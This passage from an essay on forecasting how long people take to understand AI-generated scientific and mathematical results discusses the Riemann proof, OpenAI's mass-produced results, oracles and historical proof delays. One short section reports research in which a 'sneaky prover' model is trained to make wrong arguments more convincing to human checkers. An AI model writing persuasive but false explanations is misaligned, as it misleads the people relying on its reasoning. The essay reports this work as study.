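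A fair estimate of how long people take to understand AI's results has to include the results they don't understand yet. Suppose AI systems produce ten results in January 2027. People understand four of them within a month, and the other six are still unexplained at the end of 2028. A forecaster who looks only at the four will conclude that understanding takes less than a month, but the median delay for all ten is more than 23 months and may turn out to be much longer.

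Kohli's examples from Google DeepMind include many results of that kind. More than three million scientists have used AlphaFold's database of protein structures, and the materials program GNoME has predicted 380,000 stable materials. These results are very useful, but a list of stable materials doesn't explain why they are stable. Kohli's comparison with a telescope fits them well, since astronomers still had to explain what they saw. Supporters of the view can reply that AI systems are getting much better at writing explanations, so past delays are a poor guide to future ones. The subspace paper supports this reply, but it is only one case.

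### Does a readable explanation give the real reason?

An AI system might also produce an explanation that satisfies people but isn't the reason the result holds. Kirchner and colleagues showed that this is possible, because training can make wrong arguments more convincing as well as make right ones clearer. People became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's.

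In mathematics this danger is limited. A valid proof gives a reason why the theorem is true, even if the AI system found the theorem in a different way. If Holtz or somebody else completes a short proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people who understand that proof will understand why the hypothesis holds, even if they never understand Alpöge and Claude's original. The main risk is that the written version doesn't match the Lean proof, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, and contains an error. Formalizing the written version in Lean as well would reveal the error.

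In the natural sciences the danger is greater, because no proof checker can verify an explanation of why a drug works or a material conducts. Suppose an AI system predicts that a new alloy will resist corrosion, and explains that a thin layer of oxide protects it. The alloy may resist corrosion, but for a different reason. Metallurgists can test the explanation by using it to predict something new, such as what happens when they scratch the layer off in a room without oxygen and then expose the bare metal to salt water. If the metal corrodes immediately, the explanation gains support. If it stays intact, the layer wasn't what protected it.

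Krenn's entanglement principle passed this kind of test when physicists used it to design experiments that the program had not given them. The explanation of the extra ring in the gravitational-wave detector is less certain, because Adhikari's team could say only that it was probably right. Outside mathematics, an AI system may write a readable explanation on the day of a discovery, but people may still need months or years of experiments to learn whether it is true.

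### What the view predicts about the delay

The cases in which people succeeded in understanding an AI's result suggest a delay of weeks or months. Krenn's group needed weeks for early designs and almost no time with Theseus, Adhikari's team needed months for the ring, and the subspace paper was readable on release. Someone who holds this view should therefore expect a median delay of less than a year in mathematics, falling as AI systems get better at explaining. The delay should be longer in sciences that depend on experiments, and for proofs that draw on as much mathematics as the Riemann proof does.

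With delays this short, when people understand a result depends mostly on when AI discovers it. In the potato blight example, a forecaster who shares this view might raise the chance that biologists understand a confirmed compound from 50% to 90%. The overall chance would then rise from 36% to about 65% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), even though the forecaster expects AI to make the same discoveries as before.

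The prediction applies only to results that somebody tries to understand. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. If each result took two specialists a month, understanding them all would take about 63 person-years. Better explanations from AI would reduce that total, but people would still have to choose to read them.

The Riemann proof will be an early test of this view. If the view is right, there is a better than even chance that by the end of 2027 somebody will publish a complete written proof, including the bound, that number theorists can follow without relying on Lean. If they still need Lean for the bound at the end of 2029, the view will have been wrong about the most closely studied AI proof so far.

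## The view that AI's results will outrun human understanding

On this view, the Riemann proof is an early example of a gap between AI's results and human understanding that will keep widening. People who hold this view expect AI systems to produce correct results that people absorb too slowly or not at all, leaving a growing share of established science that nobody understands. They think this could happen because an AI system may predict well without offering a theory, because a result may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow, or because results may arrive faster than people can read them. Each mechanism leads to a different forecast, because better explanations from AI would help much more with some than with others.

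### Accurate predictions without a theory

People could predict things they didn't understand long before computers. The World Economic Forum's *What does artificial intelligence mean for the future of science?* (2018) describes how astronomers used Ptolemy's system of circles within circles for more than a millennium to predict the movements of the planets. It worked rather well, but nobody knew why. Newton's equations explained the movements and let astronomers find planets they had never seen. The essay forecast that "AI oracles" would put scientists back in Ptolemy's position, with excellent predictions they couldn't explain.

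Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, define an oracle as an algorithm that predicts accurately without showing how its inputs lead to its outputs. Their best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape a protein chain folds into from its sequence of amino acids. The predicted shape doesn't show how the chain folds into it. The paper quotes the chemist Alan Fersht, who called working out the folding pathway "a different type of challenge" from predicting the structure.

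In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram suspects that such networks mostly match parts of a protein to proteins from their training and find plausible ways to join them. They have probably also found previously unknown regularities in proteins. If so, biologists might be able to extract them.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called the wider problem the anthropocentric predicament. When people did every step of science themselves, its methods had to fit human abilities. Now that machines exceed those abilities at some tasks, people have to judge methods they can't follow.

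A hidden method doesn't always matter, as Kaiser and colleagues show with an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A computer can calculate a factorial, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, in more than one way, and a scientist who needs the answer has no reason to care which. Sullivan thinks the problem with oracles is that nobody has tested whether the connections they have learned exist in the world. An oracle may rely on a correlation that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere, and its users won't know where it fails.

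Kaiser and colleagues also reply to the worry about opacity. Nobody needs scientists to submit measurements of their brain activity with a paper, because others can judge the theory itself. An AI system could likewise produce a theory people can understand even if its own workings stay hidden.

Suppose one AI system predicts when each cable on a bridge will snap, and engineers can't tell how. A second system, just as opaque, produces a rule that the number of times a cable can be loaded before it snaps falls with the fourth power of the load. Engineers can work out for themselves that doubling the load cuts a cable's life to a sixteenth. They can also test the rule on other cables and find where it stops working.

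In mathematics this reply largely succeeds, because a proof is an argument that people can study no matter what produced it. In biology the reply is mostly a hope. Kaiser and colleagues call an AI system that produces new theories a "moonshot", and AlphaFold 2 is not such a system. The reply also assumes that a compact theory exists.

### Truths that may have no short explanation

Wolfram argues that many systems have no shortcut for predicting what they will do. Even someone who knows a system's rules exactly may have to work through every step to find out. He calls this computational irreducibility.

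Rows of black and white cells provide a small example. The first row is endless and white except for one black cell, and each new row is made from the one before it. Under one rule, a cell turns black if it or either of its neighbours was black. The black region then grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we can work out without drawing the rows that it contains exactly 2,000,001 cells after a million steps.

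Wolfram's best-known rule, called rule 30, is hardly more complicated:

- If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour was black.
- If its left neighbour was black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour were both white.

From the same starting row, the centre cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues without any obvious pattern. Wolfram expects that the only way to find its colour after a million steps is to compute the rows in between. That takes about a trillion cell updates. A computer can do this easily, but a person doing one update per second would need more than 31,000 years.

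Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find a shortcut for a similar system. The network had about 800,000 parameters and trained on 32 million examples. It continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly but only roughly reproduced the complicated parts. One network's failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Wolfram's general argument also depends on his unproven principle that nearly all complicated processes are equally sophisticated as computations.

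Even if Wolfram is right, irreducibility supports this view less than it first seems to. It limits AI systems as much as people, and Wolfram uses it to argue that AI will never "solve science". It also applies to a system's outcomes, so people can still understand the rules. Anyone can understand rule 30 in a minute and explain the colour of any cell in the first few rows, but people may never have a short explanation of why a particular cell in row one million is black. Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can describe without running the whole system. Science has mostly studied these pockets.

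Irreducibility would put results beyond human understanding if AI systems began to settle important questions by computations too long for anyone to follow and no shorter argument was available. Some mathematical truths are provably like this. If a formula could take the length of any theorem and give a maximum length for its shortest proof, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this, so any such formula must fail for some theorems, whose shortest proofs exceed the limit it gives. The argument does not show whether any of these are theorems that mathematicians care about.

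A long first proof is weak evidence that a theorem has no short one, as the shrinking of the Riemann archive showed. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, the AI researcher Stan Letovsky (2026) suggests that a proof found by an AI system may often have a more comprehensible equivalent. He proposes size as an obvious measure of comprehensibility, counting only what a proof adds to a shared library of known definitions and theorems.

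Suppose a proof of 10,000 lines repeats the same 200-line argument 40 times. Stating that argument once and citing it in a single line each time cuts the proof to 2,240 lines. The reader also learns that the 40 passages share an idea, which was hidden in the original proof.

Moving material into a library shortens a proof, but this helps only readers who know the library. A specialist may need a week to follow a ten-page proof that uses standard results, while a newcomer needs years to learn those results first. Some proofs may also be hard to compress. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) imagines an AI system settling a question with a huge case-by-case proof that "should" be replaced by a structural argument. He would regard the work as unfinished until somebody found that argument, but it may not exist.

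### More results than people can read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Torres counted 377 results). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, 42% had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

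The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. At that rate, a single copy running continuously could have produced the whole release in under seven weeks.

Many of the papers were hard to read. The group theorist Henry Wilton, who cared about at least thirteen of the problems, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the papers seemed to "vary wildly in quality" and would take months to check and digest. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he thought people had understood almost none of the proofs.

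Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. She found OpenAI's proof of it too badly written to read without AI help. The proof relied on earlier work, with no explanation of how that work got around known obstacles. When she asked another OpenAI model for the main claims about one part of the construction, the model had to combine statements from all over the paper.

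Some mathematicians recognised ideas in the solutions at once. Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, which he called "deeply creative". The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. But recognising an idea is only a first step towards understanding a paper, and some papers can't be read alone. One 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other new results from the same release.

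New results can also supersede earlier ones that people are still studying. A 199-page paper in the release proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists had about six weeks to study it before Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis.

If AI produces results faster than people can study them, people can fall behind even when each result is easy to follow. Suppose AI produces 400 results a year in some field, and its specialists can work through 100 a year in the order they appear. A result released at the end of the second year is number 800 in the queue, so specialists reach it at the end of the eighth year, six years later. One released at the end of the fifth year waits fifteen years. If better explanations doubled the specialists' speed, the fifteen-year wait would fall to five, but waits would still grow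 every year.

Specialists would not read the results in order. If they read only the 100 most important each year, they would understand those within about a year but would never understand three quarters of the total. A forecaster would then need to know whether a question about when people will understand "AI's results" refers to the most important results or a typical one.

Idrissi points out that five years ago the daily list of new papers already contained too much mathematics for one person to read. Mathematicians coped by specialising, so that each paper still had someone who understood it. AI can help them read as well as write, as it helped Moshkovitz. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, accepts that human understanding limits how fast anyone can do mathematics, but expects that the work could still go much faster with a person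 involved. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding major AI results.

These remedies raise the number of results that people can understand each year, but they close the gap only if that number grows faster than AI's output. So far, companies have found it much easier to produce proofs than to explain them.

### The legibility problem and the comparison with chess

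The Asimov Press essay *The Legibility Problem*, by the computational biologist Matthew Carter, combines several of these worries. Carter defines the problem as the risk that scientific knowledge from AI becomes incompatible with human understanding. AI systems might express their findings in concepts that people don't have, or write for other AI systems. The problem would remain even if researchers could see everything happening inside the systems, because it concerns their output.

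Carter mainly compares science with chess. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the match was close. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017, AlphaZero played so well that a human partner added nothing. Carter thinks science is entering the stage where humans and computers work best together, and that this stage will be short in science too.

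Chess also offers some comfort, since Carter acknowledges that today's top grandmasters are the strongest ever, partly because they study engines.

Science differs from chess in two ways that matter to a forecast. Carter points out that an engine can't change how the pieces move, whereas a scientific revolution can change the concepts people use to describe the world. That could make AI's science harder to follow than its chess. Science also has no equivalent of checkmate to settle whether a theory is right. In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot observes that players trust an engine's move because the engine wins. A scientific theory can make accurate predictions for years and then fail under conditions nobody has tried. Scientists who understand the theory are more likely to foresee where it will fail.

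Carter also argues that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed", and that many could go unused. His own example of metformin counts against this, since doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug for over 70 years without fully understanding how it works. Carter replies that metformin came from a long chain of human experiments, which AI's discoveries may lack. But people could run trials of an AI-designed drug too. They need to know how to make it, what dose to give and whether it is safe, and none of that requires knowing why it works.

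Jeannot compares AI-driven science to the industrial revolution. A scientist used to follow a question from beginning to end, as a craftsman followed a product. AI systems now take over separate stages while people supervise. Jeannot fears that scientists will still be able to predict and control the world but not explain why it is as it is. He is concerned about theories as well as models. He thinks AI systems could build theories on concepts no person chose, leaving scientists unable to argue about them or extend them. Kaiser and colleagues' reply about opacity doesn't address this concern, because the output itself would be unintelligible. However, neither Jeannot nor Carter gives an example of such a theory, so it remains only a possibility.

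Jeannot's argument about volume has more evidence behind it. He wrote in June 2026 that no community of reviewers could evaluate ten times the current number of papers, and OpenAI's release came four months later. He adds that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of AI authors, and that institutions may hire fewer doctoral students if AI can do their work. In the queue example, specialists might then get through fewer than 100 results a year while output rose.

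### Believing that one understands

People may also fall behind without noticing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. People often mistake access to an explanation for understanding it. For example, someone who has used a zip for years may feel sure they know how it works until they have to explain it. Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to strengthen this illusion, because the tools supply fluent answers on demand. They also warn that scientists may come to study mainly the questions AI handles well, and mistake these for all the questions worth asking.

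Later experiments have measured something close to the illusion. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI, and they did not realise they had learned less. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. The participants overestimated their scores by about four points.

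Neither experiment involved scientists, who know more about their subjects and have stronger reasons to check. The exam is still a useful model for forecasters because it tested students on new problems instead of asking how much they had learned.

The distinction already matters in mathematics. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A new preprint server, Hexagon, requires contributors to disclose how much of their paper they understand. Over several years, their answers could show whether understanding is falling behind. But if Messeri and Crockett are right, contributors will overestimate their understanding, and a forecasting question that relied on their answers would resolve "yes" too easily.

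### Where people would fall behind first

The argument from the volume of AI's results best withstands the objections, because even perfectly clear papers take time to read. The argument from opacity holds where scientists want predictions and no compact theory follows from them. Some truths certainly can't be explained briefly, but nobody has shown that a major AI result is one of them.

In mathematics, someone who holds this view should expect people to understand the most famous results within a few years and leave most of the rest unread. They should also expect that by the end of 2028, specialists will have published their own explanations of fewer than half of the 372 solutions OpenAI released in October. If specialists have explained most of them by then, people can keep up with far more than this view allows.

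In molecular biology and materials science, useful predictions should come long before theories. Someone who holds this view might put the chance that biologists understand a confirmed compound for potato blight by 2040 at 20% instead of 50%. The overall chance would then fall from 36% to about 14% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2). AI could still find the compound on schedule, and farmers could be using it everywhere.

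Meteorologists know the equations for moving air, and AI can predict the weather from patterns in past data. People may never have a short explanation of why it rained in one town on one afternoon, but they can still understand storms in general.

The view is weakest for fundamental physics, where the great theories of the past fit on a page. Jeannot asks whether an AI system with all the data available in 1905 could have discovered special relativity. If an AI system produced a theory like that today, physicists would probably find it strange, but they could start working through its equations right away.

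## The view that human effort sets the date

People who hold this view think that human effort determines when people will understand the science AI produces. AI can supply a result, and even a good explanation of it, but somebody has to learn the explanation, connect it with what they already know and teach it to others. Physicists still have to work through a new theory even if it fits on one page. A forecaster should therefore ask who will do this work, what they will gain from it and whether they have the training.

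The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) apply this to the Riemann proof in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. Mathematicians' institutions will partly determine whether they have the will, time and resources to work out which of the proof's ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

### Thurston and the field that emptied

This view is older than AI systems that can prove theorems. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are only one means to it. He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose because people knew the theorem was true but still wanted to understand why, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

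Thurston drew on his own experience as a young topologist, when he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising each other not to enter it, and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston believed that plenty of good questions remained. He thought people stayed away because his papers assumed background that few readers had, and because others had nothing to gain from working in the field. They wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to get credit for theorems.

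Thurston took a different approach to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary space up close. He taught the background first, sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish his theorems, which left some for others to prove. Readers told him that their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. The field grew, and by 1994 many mathematicians could work in it with confidence.

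How quickly people learned a proof also depended on what they already knew. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts. For other parts it was the other way round. Anyone forecasting how long a proof will take to understand has to specify who will be reading it.

Thurston's two fields differed in many ways, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment, and he was better known by the time he worked on the second. He was also defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote his essay often forget this context. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate,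 but they thought he had steered the discussion away from whether readers could rely on the written record. Lean removes most of that worry for AI's proofs. It doesn't address the problem that drove mathematicians out of Thurston's first field, and an AI system can prove theorems much faster than he did.

### Bessis's theorem economy

Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, attributes the problem to how mathematicians are rewarded. They create value by inventing concepts that help people think, but they earn jobs and prizes by proving theorems, an arrangement he calls the theorem economy. It worked because hard theorems usually required new concepts, so a mathematician who proved one had almost certainly invented something useful. AI systems can now prove a theorem without supplying the concept. Whoever works out the concept afterwards gets little reward,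 because the credit for the theorem is already gone.

Bessis once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to do so.

His main example is Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers were partway through a multiyear project to formalize it in Lean when the company Math Inc, building on some of their insights, finished first with 200,000 lines of AI-written code. Somebody still had to turn that code into general, reusable mathematics that fitted the rest of the library, a step the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonization. But Math Inc had already taken the credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proofs, advised young people to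 work on less glamorous projects that AI companies were less likely to ruin.

In the same essay, published in April 2026, Bessis imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. He did not expect exactly this, but something close to it happened seven months later, with over 17 million lines.

His argument fits less well with what mathematicians did next. Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz all published simplifications or explanations of the Riemann proof within two weeks, though none could be the first to prove the theorem. Hadari and Koberda report that mathematicians also responded to OpenAI's October release with seminars, written explanations and attempts to generalise the results. Even the sphere-packing project continued. In an August 2026 talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, Sidharth Hariharan used it as an example of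 how to canonise a proof that a computer has already checked.

People can therefore still gain something by explaining a result that AI got to first. They gain most when the result is famous, and Sernau's employer, Anthropic, also had an interest in making the proof readable. Bessis's argument is more convincing for the hundreds of lesser theorems that AI has proved, where an explanation would bring little attention. He gives no timeline, but he would accept a long delay in applied work. If AI found equations that sped up the design of fusion reactors, he thinks it would be reasonable to build the reactors and wait a century or two to understand why they work.

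### Does a proof need readers?

De Toffoli and Duede go further and treat readers as part of what makes something a proof. They argue that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and that those ideas could be shared. Such a proof gives people a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can go through the argument themselves. De Toffoli and Duede accept that these proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, which other mathematicians can find and repair because they can follow the argument.

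The obvious reply is that an argument is correct or incorrect whether or not anyone reads it. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) presents a definition of proof from the mathematician David Hilbert that does not require a reader. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "if A, then B". For example, if the list contains "this number is divisible by 6" and "if this number is divisible by 6, it is even", then "this number is even" can be added. Lean's rules are more elaborate, but the Riemann proof meets the same kind of standard.

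This reply is right about correctness. The point about taking someone's word is also weaker for Lean than it seems, since anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check. They have to trust the software, but not Alpöge or Anthropic.

The reply does not show that mathematicians want only correctness. Nesterov himself calls the claim that they work to Hilbert's standard "a convenient lie", because he knows of nobody who has tried to publish a paper that strictly follows it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. For instance, a flawed proof may introduce a method that others use for decades, while a flawless one may teach them nothing. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*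 (2026), replies that mathematics also has value in finding out what is true "independently of our ability to understand it", a view that is consistent with valuing understanding too.

The disagreement makes "proved" as ambiguous as "solved" for a forecaster. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 by Hilbert's definition, but by De Toffoli and Duede's definition nobody has proved it yet. The date of a proof in their sense depends on how soon people write an argument that others can follow.

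### How programmers come to understand code

Software engineers have long had to make sense of code that others wrote. For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky recorded programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. He also designed a system that searched a program for familiar patterns, which he called motifs, and replaced each with a short reference to a library. He hoped the rewritten program would be easier to understand because it consisted of things people already knew.

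Suppose ten lines of code go through a list of temperatures, compare each with the highest so far, and keep whichever is higher. A beginner can follow every line without seeing what the lines are for, while an experienced programmer recognises a search for the maximum. Thurston describes reading mathematics in much the same way. In a field he knew, he looked for the idea behind several paragraphs of equations, and once he had it, he often felt it would be easier to write out the details himself than to decipher the author's. If people understand proofs like this, how quickly they follow one depends on how many patterns they have learned through training.

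The comparison also shows why a proof might stay unread for longer than a program. The programmers in Letovsky's study had to understand the code to maintain it. Bessis points out that Lean code never runs the way ordinary software does. It sits in a library until another proof uses it. The Riemann proof will never crash for a user, so nobody will have to read it to find the cause.

### Following an explanation and keeping the skill

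People can understand a result today and lose the ability to produce or challenge anything like it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, an October paper, distinguish three parts of understanding:

- Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits.
- Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary.
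- Capability retention is a community's ability to keep using the skills involved without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

They expect people to manage comprehension fairly often, and think that heavy reliance on AI is more likely to erode the other two.

Suppose an AI system works out in 2030 why a wheat disease spreads only after wet springs, and explains it clearly enough for every plant pathologist to understand. By 2045, the pathologists who knew how to investigate such a disease without AI have retired, and their successors have always relied on the system. The successors can repeat the 2030 explanation, but when the disease appears after a dry spring, they do not know how to find out what has changed. A forecasting question about 2045 would resolve "yes" if it were about whether pathologists can explain the disease, but "no" if it were about whether they could have worked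 out the explanation without AI.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. They say that when scientists lost skills in the past, somebody else usually kept the knowledge. Few researchers now do by hand the calculations that their statistical software does, for example, but the people who wrote the software understand them. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without having saved much time. One experiment with programmers can't show what will happen to a whole science over decades, but it suggests that comprehension could arrive early and then fade.

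### Past delays between announcement and understanding

Five famous results show how long people have taken to accept and to understand difficult mathematics. The table lists these two times separately because people often accepted a result before they understood it.

| Result | Announced | Accepted as correct | Understood by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 1977 (journal), 2005 (formal verification) | The strategy, but a computer checks the cases |
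| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2005 (journal), 2014 (formal verification) | The strategy, but a computer does many of the calculations |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983 | 2004, after specialists filled a gap | By a small group, each of whom knows part of it best |
| Poincaré conjecture | 2002–03 | About 2006, with the Clay prize in 2010 | By specialists since about 2006 |
| abc conjecture (Mochizuki's papers) | 2012 | Not generally, despite journal publication in 2021 | No agreement that the argument works |

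According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. A second team cut the number of cases to 633 in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal verification in 2005. Neither result gave people an argument they could check by hand. The extra effort made the proof more certain and somewhat simpler, but people still understand only part of it.

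The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl recounts that after four years, a panel of 12 referees was 99% certain of Thomas Hales's proof but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a formal verification from 2003 to 2014. Most of this delay came from checking, because Hales understood his strategy from the beginning and could explain it.

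The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof that the list of them is complete, which spans several hundred papers. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but one case still had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages. The gap lasted so long because few people had the background to notice it or the patience to fill it. A shorter proof of the whole classification had reached ten volumes by 2023 and was still incomplete. Gorenstein, who helped start the shorter proof, died in 1992, so younger specialists have had to learn the subject to continue it.

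The Poincaré conjecture identifies the simplest closed three-dimensional space. Grigori Perelman proved it as part of a wider conjecture of Thurston's, in three terse papers he posted online. People understood the papers within about four years because Perelman built on a programme that specialists already knew, he answered their questions on a lecture tour in 2003, and several teams wrote out the details. The Clay institute took another four years to award its prize, more because of its rules than because of any lack of understanding.

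The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor for which *a* + *b* = *c*. According to the conjecture, *c* is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. In 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, so *c* is slightly larger. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof in 2012 that used a theory he had developed largely alone, and few people had the background to read it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to one crucial step, which Mochizuki still defends.

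Specialists still disagree with Mochizuki. The mathematicians' wiki nLab treats the disputed step of his proof as refuted. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Joshi argues that Mochizuki was right to think that certain structures exist but did not prove it, which leaves the proof incomplete. *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki's April 2026 progress report, presents Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it, but gives only skeletal code for the disputed step.

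Perelman and Mochizuki both posted difficult papers online and left others to make sense of them. Perelman's proof was correct, whereas Mochizuki's may have a gap that no amount of reading will fill, because readers can't understand why a step works if it doesn't. So the shared background that Thurston emphasized may not be the only reason mathematicians had more success understanding Perelman's proof.

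Lausson (2026), in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »*, reports that on 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the abc conjecture produced with Claude, but that none of the 41 files he released contained proofs. If the proof is correct, it will settle the conjecture but not whether Mochizuki's argument for it works.

### Why old delays may mislead

AI could make future delays much shorter, because checking took up much of the time in the table. Hales's formal verification took eleven years. In September 2026, Udinmwen reported in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. A gap like the one in the classification could hardly last two decades if a computer checked every step at the start. Readers can also ask an AI system to explain a passage as often as they like. *The Siren Call of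 Silicon Leviathan* reports a prediction by Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers that mathematicians would need only some weeks to understand an AI proof about fluid flow. They expected understanding to come after the proof instead of before it.

AI could also make delays longer. In all five cases, a person had found the argument and could answer questions about it, even if the answers did not always satisfy people. But Alpöge couldn't explain all of the Riemann proof when he announced it. AI's proofs may also be harder to read. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that the average distance from a proof back to the earlier results it cites is 111.2 for AI's proofs and 86.3 for people's. When a proof draws on distant results, a reader has to remember or look up more.

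Checking a proof also gave people a reason to read it. Referees who spent four years on the Kepler proof learned a great deal about it, and the teams who checked Perelman's papers wrote the accounts that others learned from. When Lean checks a proof, people no longer have that reason to read it. AI therefore removes the part of the delay during which many people came to understand the proof.

The table is also limited because all five results were famous enough to attract readers. A forecaster who uses these delays as a reference class should expect to learn little from them about an obscure theorem.

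### Dates that depend on people

Someone who holds this view should first forecast how much work people will do, and then forecast a date. Suppose explaining the hard bound in the Riemann proof would take 12 person-years. Six specialists, each spending half their time on it, would finish in four years, while two would need twelve. If AI halved the work, the six would need two years and the two would need six, so the larger group would finish sooner without AI than the smaller group would with it. Real projects don't divide this neatly, but the number of specialists can matter as much as the quality of AI's explanations.

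Incentives affect how many people work on explaining what AI has found. Collas (2026) asks whether anyone will keep funding the slow work that builds shared understanding. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for explaining AI's results, and universities to give more credit for mentoring, textbooks and reviews. If institutions make these changes, forecasters should expect earlier dates, especially for results that bring little fame.

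Training works more slowly, since a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may need until about 2032 to become a specialist. If universities admit fewer students because AI can prove theorems, the effect on understanding will hardly show before the 2030s but will then last for years. Forecasts for 2040 should therefore depend heavily on what universities do now.

In the potato blight example, suppose a forecaster puts a 60% chance on someone funding a five-year programme to find out why the compound works. The forecaster gives biologists a 70% chance of understanding a confirmed compound by 2040 with the programme, and 20% without it. The weighted average is 50% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2), which gives the same overall chance as before, 36%. If a funder announces the programme, the overall chance rises to about 50% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). If every funder declines, perhaps because farmers who already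 have healthy potatoes see no reason to pay, it falls to about 14%.

OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on some of its mathematical results, which would let us test this view. If human effort sets the date, specialists should understand the results that get workshops much sooner than equally important and difficult ones that don't, even though the same model wrote the papers. If both groups of results take about as long to understand, human effort matters less than proponents of this view think.

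## What should count as humans understanding a result

Comparing how quickly specialists understand two groups of results requires deciding when they have understood each one. A forecasting question about understanding also can't be resolved until its criteria define the word. The most useful definitions for a question writer describe what people who understand something can do, because a resolver can check that.

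### De Regt's account of understanding

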